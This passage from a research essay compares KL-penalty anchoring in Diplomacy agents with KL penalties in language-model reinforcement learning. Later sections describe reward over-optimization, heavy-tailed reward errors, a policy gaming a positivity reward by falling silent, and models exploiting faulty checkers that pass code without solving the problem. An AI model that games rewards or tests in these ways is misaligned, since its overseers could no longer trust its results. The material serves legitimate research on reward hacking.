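piKL-HedgeBot takes its candidate actions from the imitation policy, so a novel move almost never reaches the search. Diplodocus takes its candidates from a proposal network that changes during self-play, so new play can build up in small steps. If a slightly unusual action is proposed and scores well, the player types with a weaker KL penalty choose it, and the network learns to propose it more often.

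Very rare moves seldom become candidates in the search. If training draws 250 actions for each player, as DORA's did, a move with probability 1 in 10,000 is drawn in about 2.5% of searches and a one-in-a-million move in about 0.025%. The move must also rank among the 50 most probable actions drawn. Diplodocus also trained without DORA's double-oracle search, which might have found such moves.

In their 2021 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues measured what such lists can miss. Two copies of the same agent played the France-against-Austria variant, and one of them could also try local changes to its likely orders during the game. This extra search helped in all three such comparisons, and in one of them the copy using it averaged 59%, with a standard error of two points. Trying random legal orders instead helped only the weakest of the three agents. The results show that a trained proposal network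 can leave out moves good enough to change the outcome of games. They don't show how much Diplodocus misses, because these agents had no human anchor.

### Does an anchor limit an agent to human strength?

It is tempting to conclude that an agent anchored to human play can't become much better than people. The argument has three premises:

1. An imitation policy plays no better than the people it imitates.
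2. The penalty keeps the agent close to the imitation policy.
3. A policy close to human play can't be much stronger than human play.

Imitation policies usually play worse than the people they learned from, but not always. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia chess models appear to outplay the people they imitate when they always play their most probable move. Different players make different mistakes, so choosing the most common move avoids many of them.

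Whether the penalty keeps the agent close to human play depends on its weight. At Diplodocus's usual weight, the penalty is small even for a move that humans would make one time in a million, and Jacob and colleagues' bound on the divergence is too loose to rule out any departure from human play.

An agent can stay close to human play and still be much stronger than people, even at larger weights. Suppose a game contains 20 critical decisions and people find the best move 70% of the time. A person then finds all 20 with probability $0.7^{20}$, or less than one in a thousand. An agent that always found them would play far better than people without making a novel move. At $\lambda=0.0001$, the penalty for always choosing a move that people choose 70% of the time is 0.004 percentage points. In the chess results, a well-chosen amount of search likewise made Maia1900 both much stronger and slightly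 more human-like.

Diplodocus scored well above most of the people it played, and one expert thought some of its unexpected moves were better than a human's. Its anchor therefore did not limit it to an average player's level, but it is unclear whether it surpassed the best players.

An experiment in the 2021 paper helps to distinguish the effect of choosing better among human moves from the effect of having better candidate moves. HumanDNVI-NPU was trained with candidates from a fixed human policy but used a learned proposal network in its test games. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested a version that kept the human candidates in the test games. The table compares both versions, after 50,000 training updates, with SearchBot retrained on the same network design.

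| Candidates in test games | Value network | Score among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| Human policy | Trained on human games | 13.9 ± 1.7 |
| Human policy | Trained by self-play | 25.7 ± 2.1 |
| Learned proposal network | Trained by self-play | 36.3 ± 2.4 |

Limiting the agent to human proposals cut its score from 36.3% to 25.7%, a drop of more than three times the standard error of the difference. After 300,000 updates, the gap was smaller (28.4% to 22.9%). Human proposals are therefore a real handicap, but even with them the agent scored far above parity, and better judgment of positions added about as much to its score as the learned proposals did.

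The learned proposals weren't necessarily new to people. The network had learned from searches that chose only among human candidates, so much of its advantage may come from filling the list with good human moves instead of common ones. The same network probably also chose the moves for the next two movement phases before the value network scored the board, in which case the candidates weren't the only difference in the comparison. HumanDNVI-NPU had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the penalty's effect.

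### Why anchored agents have not introduced new conventions

The argument for a human limit is stronger for cooperation. There is no report from the experiments with piKL-HedgeBot, Diplodocus or Cicero of an agent introducing a new way of cooperating and getting people to use it. This is weak evidence by itself, because none of the experiments tested for it. Players in the 2022 tournament were also anonymous, so nobody could learn the agent's habits over several games.

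The design of these agents gives a better reason to expect no new joint manoeuvres. Suppose a joint manoeuvre would gain each of two allies five percentage points, but people play each half only one time in 10,000. If the ally behaves like a person, the agent can expect to gain 0.0005 points by playing its half. The penalty for playing it is 0.09 points even at the lowest weight, and the agent also gives up the four points it could have gained by cooperating in the usual way.

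Removing the penalty on the agent's own moves wouldn't change this choice, because the agent predicts that a human-like ally won't join in, and the new manoeuvre is a bad move without the ally. Diplodocus predicts a mixture of four player types. The two with the largest weights would incur penalties of 9.2 and 92 points for their half of a manoeuvre worth five, so they would refuse even if they were certain that the agent would do its part.

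An agent could still accept early failures to teach its ally a new convention. If the ally caught on after three failed attempts, the agent would have lost 12 points and would need 12 more turns, at one extra point each, to recover them. That could be worthwhile in a long game, and more easily over many games with the same partner. However, Diplodocus has no good way to estimate the value of teaching. It searches only one turn ahead, and its networks learned from human games and self-play, neither of which shows how a person learns a new convention from a partner.

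### Are DORA's conventions better than human ones?

DORA found ways of playing that people don't use, so other stable ways of playing probably exist, but its results don't show that these are better than how human-anchored agents play.

The total score in Diplomacy is fixed, so a better convention can help the allies who use it only at the expense of players who don't. In Hanabi, the players share one score, so a better convention helps the whole team, and researchers can compare two conventions by having the users of each play among themselves.

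The one-versus-six tests can't measure this advantage because the agent playing alone has no ally that shares its conventions. SearchBot's poor result against six DORAs shows how badly an outsider does in that group, but not how two DORAs would do against two allied SearchBots in the same game. DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU did about equally badly when each played alone against six copies of the other, which gives no reason to prefer either one's conventions.

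Bakhtin and colleagues describe DORA as a way to explore equilibria without the constraint of human habits. This suggests that researchers could use it alongside anchored agents. Self-play from scratch could produce candidate conventions, and researchers could then test whether people can learn them and do better with them.

### What people have learned from superhuman programs

The case for anchoring leaves out that people can learn new conventions. If people adopted an agent's new moves, those moves would become compatible with human play. The best evidence that people learn from superhuman programs comes from Go.

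*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, reports that the quality of individual decisions in Go stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points above its old level in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

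Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million decisions by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, players made fewer mistakes and more often made moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions. Some of this was probably copying, since human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. But Shin and colleagues found that memorizing the programs' moves did not fully explain the improvement.

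*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that serious players now routinely use Go programs to study and review their games. They can try a move, see the program's reply and compare its evaluations as often as they like.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested the teaching of new ideas directly in chess. They proceeded in three steps:

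1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same search, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished them. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept only concepts that helped another program learn to choose AlphaZero's moves and that contained information absent from human games.
3. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's solutions.

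In one position, most players would continue the attack on the black king by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only way to keep White's advantage.

The grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that all four improved after studying for a fixed period. There were only four players, and each was compared with their own earlier results, so practice could explain part of the gain. The test measured agreement with AlphaZero, not success in games. Still, the results suggest that even the best human players can learn unfamiliar ideas from a program.

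If people learn, an anchor trained on old games goes out of date. Jacob and colleagues' Go policy, for example, learned only from games played before these changes, so it would probably penalize some moves that professionals now make routinely. Retraining the anchor on newer games would reduce the penalty for those moves. If a move's human probability rose from one in a million to one in 100, its penalty would fall from $13.8\lambda$ to $4.6\lambda$.

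### Why a partner's convention is harder to learn

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, so a player who learns a strong new move can use it at once against anyone. In Diplomacy, a player who learns a new convention for support orders has to find an ally who knows it, and using it loses points until enough players have learned it.

An unfamiliar convention is also harder to recognize as worth learning than a strong move in Go. The Go move leads to a better position, which the opponent can examine afterwards with a program. An unfamiliar support order that nobody matches looks like a mistake. Even if another player guesses that it was a signal, they can't tell from the failed order what response would have made it work. A program can't calculate the order's value either, because that depends on what the other players will do.

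These obstacles can be overcome, since expert Hanabi players have learned shared conventions from online forums. But those players had written explanations and wanted to coordinate, and Hanabi partners have no reason to deceive each other. In Diplomacy, a player who proposes a new form of cooperation may be planning an attack.

### An experiment that could tell the two apart

Researchers could test this difference in no-press Diplomacy by having people play a series of games with an agent that keeps the same name throughout. They would first need a tactic and a convention that do not appear in human games. DORA's self-play could supply candidates for both, but the researchers would have to check that the tactic works whatever the neighbours do and that the convention works between players who know it.

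One group would play with an agent that uses the new tactic, and another with an agent that uses the new convention. Half of each group would receive a written explanation. The participants would then play among themselves, and the researchers would count how often they used the tactic or convention they had seen. If the argument above is right, the tactic should spread even without an explanation, while the convention should spread mainly among people who had read the explanation or had played many games with the same partner.

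Counting orders would be more practical than comparing scores. If scores varied as much as they did in the 2022 tournament, it would take about 400 games per group to measure the difference between two groups with a standard error of two percentage points.

The researchers could then test whether the convention is an improvement by seating two people who know it with five who don't, and comparing the pair's combined score with that of two allies who cooperate in the usual way. If the trained pairs scored higher, human-anchored agents would be missing a form of cooperation that people can learn.

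## The KL penalty in language-model training

Developers of language models used a KL penalty several years before Jacob and colleagues applied one to Diplomacy, mostly for other reasons. The two objectives have the same form, but a result about one applies to the other only if the corresponding terms play similar roles.

### From moves to answers

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt $x$, writes an answer $y$ and gets a numerical reward $r(x,y)$. Training makes answers with high rewards more probable.

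For most requests, nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its output serves as the reward. The *reference model* is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning began.

In Diplomacy, player $i$ maximizes

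$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

The language model $\pi$ maximizes, on average over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

| Diplomacy | Language model |
|---|---|
| Board position | Prompt $x$ |
| Action: one turn's orders for all of a player's units | Whole answer $y$ |
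| Anchor policy $\tau_i$, trained to imitate players | Reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Penalty weight $\beta$ |
| Expected game score, estimated by a value network | Reward $r(x,y)$, often from a reward model |
| Policies of the other players, $\pi_{-i}$ | Usually nothing |

No program can add up the divergence over all possible answers, but it can estimate the sum from the answers it samples. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

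$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Suppose the trained model gave the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the reference model gave them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithms of the ratios are 0.69, 0 and 1.79, which add up to 2.48. With $\beta=0.1$, the program subtracts about 0.25 from the answer's reward. The sum can be negative for a single answer, but its average over the model's own answers is the KL divergence, which cannot. With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the *nat*.

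The penalized optimum also has the form derived for Diplomacy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates this result for agents that take many steps, with the whole sequence of steps in place of the answer.

The values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are not comparable. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, whereas a reward model's scores have no natural unit, and doubling them all has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. The penalties also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Diplodocus's search weighs one turn's departure from human play against the expected score for the whole game, and its value network does not count penalties on later turns. A language model's penalty covers every token of the answer.

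### Where the penalty came from

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley trace the objective to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and applied it to dialogue in 2019. Also in 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons, adjusting $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. Other developers then used the combination to train models to summarize texts and follow instructions, and it became part of the standard method used to train ChatGPT.

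Korbak and colleagues wrote that the reason for the penalty was still not widely understood. They explained that without it, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or divides it among several that tie. A model trained this way loses variety and often fluency. Researchers had observed this *distribution collapse* in translation, summarization, storytelling, dialogue and programming. A better reward function would not prevent it, and a model that produced only one story would be of little use even if that story really were the best.

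The penalized optimum avoids this. It has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence. Here the reference model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the strength of the evidence. As with $\lambda$ in the French example, a small $\beta$ lets a modest difference in reward outweigh a strong prior preference, while a large $\beta$ leaves the prior almost unchanged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the penalty weight as setting the strength of the update.

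PiKL-hedge fits the same description, with human habits as the prior and estimated scores as the evidence. But the Bayesian reading doesn't determine how strongly to weight the evidence, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

### Different reasons for the same penalty

AlphaStar's developers wanted their agent to explore well and keep a variety of strategies. StarCraft has so many possible actions that a program starting from random play would rarely find a good strategy, so they used human games to guide its search. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, most earlier work with such penalties had similar aims, including learning from fewer games. If a program could find strong strategies efficiently without human data, this reason for the penalty would no longer apply.

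Self-play does not reveal which conventions people use, so a Diplomacy agent would need the penalty even if it explored better. The penalty would become unnecessary if the agent could train with enough real people or with perfect models of them.

In training from human feedback, the KL penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers and may be badly wrong about unusual ones, so the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text that the reward model is likely to score reliably. Even with a perfect reward, distribution collapse would still need to be prevented.

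Many training programs also limit how far each update moves the model from its own recent version. This keeps learning stable, but the limit is not measured from a fixed reference, so many small updates can still move the model far from where it started.

### What happens when a model optimizes a flawed reward

Optimizing a reward model too far can make answers worse by the standard that the reward model was meant to represent. Researchers call this *over-optimization*. Measuring it with people would require an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. The experiment had four steps:

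1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher as preferred.
2. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons. In the main experiments they had 90,000 to learn from.
3. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters trained to raise its proxy score. In most runs the researchers set the KL penalty to zero and used the divergence only to measure how far the model had moved.
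4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, values chosen here only to show its shape, it gives:

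| Divergence in nats | 1 | 4 | 20 | 60 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 0.01 |

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Longer answers might be better within that data, for example, so the proxy would continue to reward length after it had stopped being useful. Random noise in the proxy doesn't easily explain the fall, because if the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing it would still raise the gold score, though some of the effort would be wasted on the noise.

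Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimization. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence.

The researchers also varied the penalty weight. At any given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

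In Diplomacy, the KL penalty had an effect beyond that of early stopping. Long training made the unpenalized HumanDNVI-NPU worse among human-like agents but improved the penalized Diplodocus-High. One likely reason is that the penalty in self-play also changes how the agent's partners behave, and therefore what the agent learns to expect from them. In the language-model experiment, by contrast, the reward model stayed the same regardless of the penalty.

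The gold model stood in for human judges, so the experiment leaves out errors that arise when people prefer an answer that merely looks good.

### How much divergence the data can support

Later research extended the curve to other training methods and to the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same curve fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, so these methods had the same problem.

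Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of these answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of $K$ nats, the average improvement in true reward is at most

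$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a larger divergence can't make up for missing data, and more data don't help a model that must stay too close to its reference. The useful divergence grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, since a thousand times as many add only about $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats.

To test the dependence on data, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in $M$. A linear fit in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to $\sqrt{\log M}$ to tell which was better. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better when the labels contained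 no noise.

In these tests, the researchers sampled 8,192 answers per prompt from a fixed model instead of training a language model by reinforcement learning. They then either picked the answer with the highest proxy score or reweighted all the answers by the formula for the penalized optimum. Their labels also came from the gold model, so the rule remains untested with human judges.

In the theoretical model, when the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, optimizing it further eventually stops helping but does no harm on average. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires both a shortage of data and a reward model that is overconfident about answers it has little information on.

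### How far the comparison with Diplomacy holds

The rules of Diplomacy define the final score exactly, but the agent lacks knowledge of how people behave. In training from human feedback, the score itself is an estimate. Diplodocus also relies on a value network that may overrate unusual positions, but self-play games end with real scores that can correct it. A fixed reward model gets no such correction when it gives high scores to bad answers. Some language-model tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, have rewards closer to a Diplomacy score.

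In training, a language model's reward usually doesn't depend on what copies of the model do, so the copies can't drift together towards a new convention as HumanDNVI's did. An over-optimized language model is most like BRBot and Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agent, which each trained against a fixed imitation of people and could learn to exploit the imitation's errors.

The reference model is also less purely human than an imitation policy, because it has learned from many kinds of text and often from further training. Aouad and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Developers often want to change some of the reference model's habits, since models trained on internet text can reproduce the insults and falsehoods in it. In Diplomacy, an agent benefits from predicting even bad human habits, because its next ally may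 have them.

The biggest difference is whose behaviour the penalty restrains. Diplodocus generally used much larger penalty weights to predict other players than to choose its own moves. The standard objective for language models has a single weight, which applies to the model's own answers, and includes no penalized prediction of anyone else. Diplodocus's success is therefore weak evidence that a language model's own output should stay close to human text. It better supports the idea that an agent needs an accurate model of the people it will deal with. In language-model training, the closest thing to such a model is the reward model.

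In both cases, the anchor may supply information that the training environment lacks. Both fields offer some support for this. Larger sets of comparisons reduced over-optimization and, according to Aouad and colleagues, justify a larger divergence from the anchor. In driving, Gigaflow's detailed rewards supplied much of what other researchers took from an anchor. A penalty seems to matter less when the missing information comes from another source.

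But a Diplomacy anchor and a reference model provide different kinds of information. The anchor describes how other players are likely to act, which directly affects the value of the agent's moves. How common an answer is under the reference model, however, is weak evidence of whether it is good. The reference model helps against over-optimization mainly indirectly, as a rough guide to where the reward model can be trusted. This guide can fail if the reward model makes enormous errors on answers that the reference model occasionally gives, or if the reference model gives too much probability to behaviour that no trusted person would show.

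### Rare answers with enormous rewards

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse very large errors in the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the reward as true quality plus an error and ask how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. If that probability falls more slowly than any exponential, the error is *heavy-tailed*.

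Suppose that the reference model's answers receive a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that high rewards come entirely from errors in the reward. Answers with rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million times and have an average reward of 2,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average reward by about 20 at a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Answers with rewards above 100,000 normally occur once in ten billion times. Giving those 0.01% of the time also adds about 20, at a divergence of only 0.0013 nats. By moving to rarer and more extreme errors, the model can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no divergence and no gain in true quality.

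For comparison, if the rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 20 would require a divergence of at least $20^2/2=200$ nats. The rule that Aouad and colleagues propose assumes normal rewards, so the objection about heavy tails still applies. With a truly heavy-tailed reward, the formula for the penalized optimum is undefined, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

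Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit. The scores from two open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Producing the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of outputs would have caused a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

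Their theorem shows that harmful policies with a low divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A bounded reward rules out this form of the problem, so it can't arise with Diplomacy scores, which range from 0 to 1. But light tails alone are not enough for safety. Gao and colleagues observed over-optimization despite light tails, and Kwa's team suggest that errors and quality were not independent in those experiments. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training from human feedback has worked.

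### An imitation that cannot rule things out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the other weakness. Even if the reference model imitates trusted people very well, staying close to it may not keep an agent close to them. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes an action the person never would.

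A careful imitator has to assign some probability to such possibilities in situations it has not seen, because its data don't show what the person would do there. Cohen and colleagues argue that this applies especially to simple behaviour. If the imitator assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the person switching permanently to some simple routine, an agent can follow that routine for ever with a total divergence of at most $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats. After a few steps of the routine, the imitator predicts more of it, so further steps add almost nothing to the divergence.

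They prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. After a simple new event, some policy can get close to the maximum reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays small. Adding training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, both as the reference model and as a simulated student. A second policy played the teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as a neutral reply and earned a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher fell silent.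 GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the teacher trained with the 20-nat limit.

A limit of 20 nats for a whole conversation sounds strict when expressed as 0.08 nats per token, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total. Silence also incurs little penalty because the reference model's predictions are conditioned on the conversation so far and adapt to the agent's odd behaviour. An imitation policy in no-press Diplomacy depends mainly on the board, so it probably adapts less, and an agent that keeps departing from human play incurs a new penalty each turn.

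The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theoretical argument requires a policy that is simple because it maximizes the reward. The silent policy was simple and scored well, but its simplicity did not come from maximizing the reward. The idealized imitator is also impossible to build, and real language models may assign probability to different possibilities.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitation with a more cautious one, which would give each action the lowest probability that it has under any of several plausible models of the trusted person. If one of those models is correct, an agent close to this imitation is also close to the person. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent would ask for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues accept that such an agent might never reach the best possible performance, and nobody yet knows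 how to compute a good approximation for a large language model.

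## What happens when language models are trained with a weak penalty or none

When the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, the KL penalty limits the damage from that model's mistakes. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. Training on these checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so flattering or padded text earns nothing extra. Since 2025, several research groups have argued that this kind of training doesn't need the penalty.

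Checkers make mistakes too, such as accepting code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much the model changes but not the direction of the change. Suppose the reference model exploits a fault in the checker in 0.1% of its answers. A divergence of at most 0.1 nats keeps the trained model's share below 4%, but 3 nats would allow about 53%. A divergence of 3 nats would also let a correct method that the reference model rarely uses become the usual one.

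### How far a model must move to answer correctly

With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula for the penalized optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the reference model is right with probability $p$, the trained model is right with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

For $p=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal trained model's probability of answering correctly is already 99.6%. Correct answers also keep their relative proportions, so if the reference model solves a problem by algebra twice as often as by geometry, the ideal trained model does too.

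A model that is always right but otherwise keeps these proportions has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$, or about 4.6 nats in this example. With $\beta=0.001$, the penalty would be only 0.0046, compared with a reward of 1.

Real training can move a model much further from the reference model, because small changes of style add up over reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens. If an 8,000-token answer departs from the reference model by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total is 400 nats. With $\beta=0.001$, the penalty is 0.4, a large part of the reward for a correct answer. A weight this small can therefore still restrain a model that reasons at length.

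### Why DAPO dropped the penalty

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the penalty in *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length before answering. They argued that training from human feedback should adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the original model. But learning to reason at length changes a model's output a great deal, so they considered the penalty unnecessary.

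DAPO builds on an earlier algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

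DAPO still limits how much the model changes in each round of training, which slows the change but doesn't keep the model near any fixed reference. Under standard settings, training stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has grown by 20% in a round. DAPO raises this limit to 28%, so a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one round. At that rate, it would pass 0.5 after 16 rounds.

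Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, when trained with DAPO, compared with 30% with plain GRPO. When the researchers added their changes one at a time, the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing problems on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, since these leave GRPO no difference in score to learn from. They did not report removing the KL penalty as a separate step, so the result shows that a model can improve a great deal without the penalty, but not whether removing it helped.

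### Keeping the penalty but moving the reference

Other researchers kept the penalty but changed the reference model used to calculate it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes one such method, ProRL (2025). According to the survey, standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the model moves so far from a fixed reference model that the penalty dominates the objective. ProRL therefore replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training. It also resets the optimizer, which clears the running averages kept from earlier updates.

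Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used such resets with a penalty weight of 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA. They accept that a model fresh from pretraining may have to move far from its starting point. But their small starting model could already reason coherently, and they found that a light penalty made its training more stable. When they continued their first training run without a reset, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, the score recovered and training progressed again. The reset changed both the reference model and the optimizer, so the recovery doesn't show which change mattered.

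The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. These gains reflect the whole training recipe, not just the penalty.

Resetting the reference has a simple effect on the ideal optimum. After the first stage, the model's policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If this policy becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies by the same factor again, and after $k$ stages the result is

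$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a single run with the weaker weight $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) gives this argument and tests it with a learned reward model. The reward model's scores were roughly the same with and without resets, as the formula suggests, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, which the formula can't explain. The path that training takes therefore seems to matter, as well as the optimum it would eventually reach.

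Resets like these would not suit self-play in Diplomacy, because a reference that moves with the model can't preserve human habits over a long run, even though it can stabilize training.

### What the penalty does to variety

A model learns little from its own attempts if they are all alike. Researchers measure this variety by *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. In the NVIDIA experiments, entropy fell sharply early in training with plain GRPO and no penalty. A penalty weight of 0.0001, DAPO's looser limit on probability increases, and a bonus for high entropy each reduced this drop. The researchers combined the penalty with DAPO's limit in their final recipe.

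High entropy doesn't guarantee that a model can solve more problems, because the model can vary its wording while repeating the same mistaken idea. Researchers measure how many problems a model can solve at all by giving it many attempts at each one.

### Do trained models solve problems that their base models cannot?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

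Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 128 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@128 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily declined.

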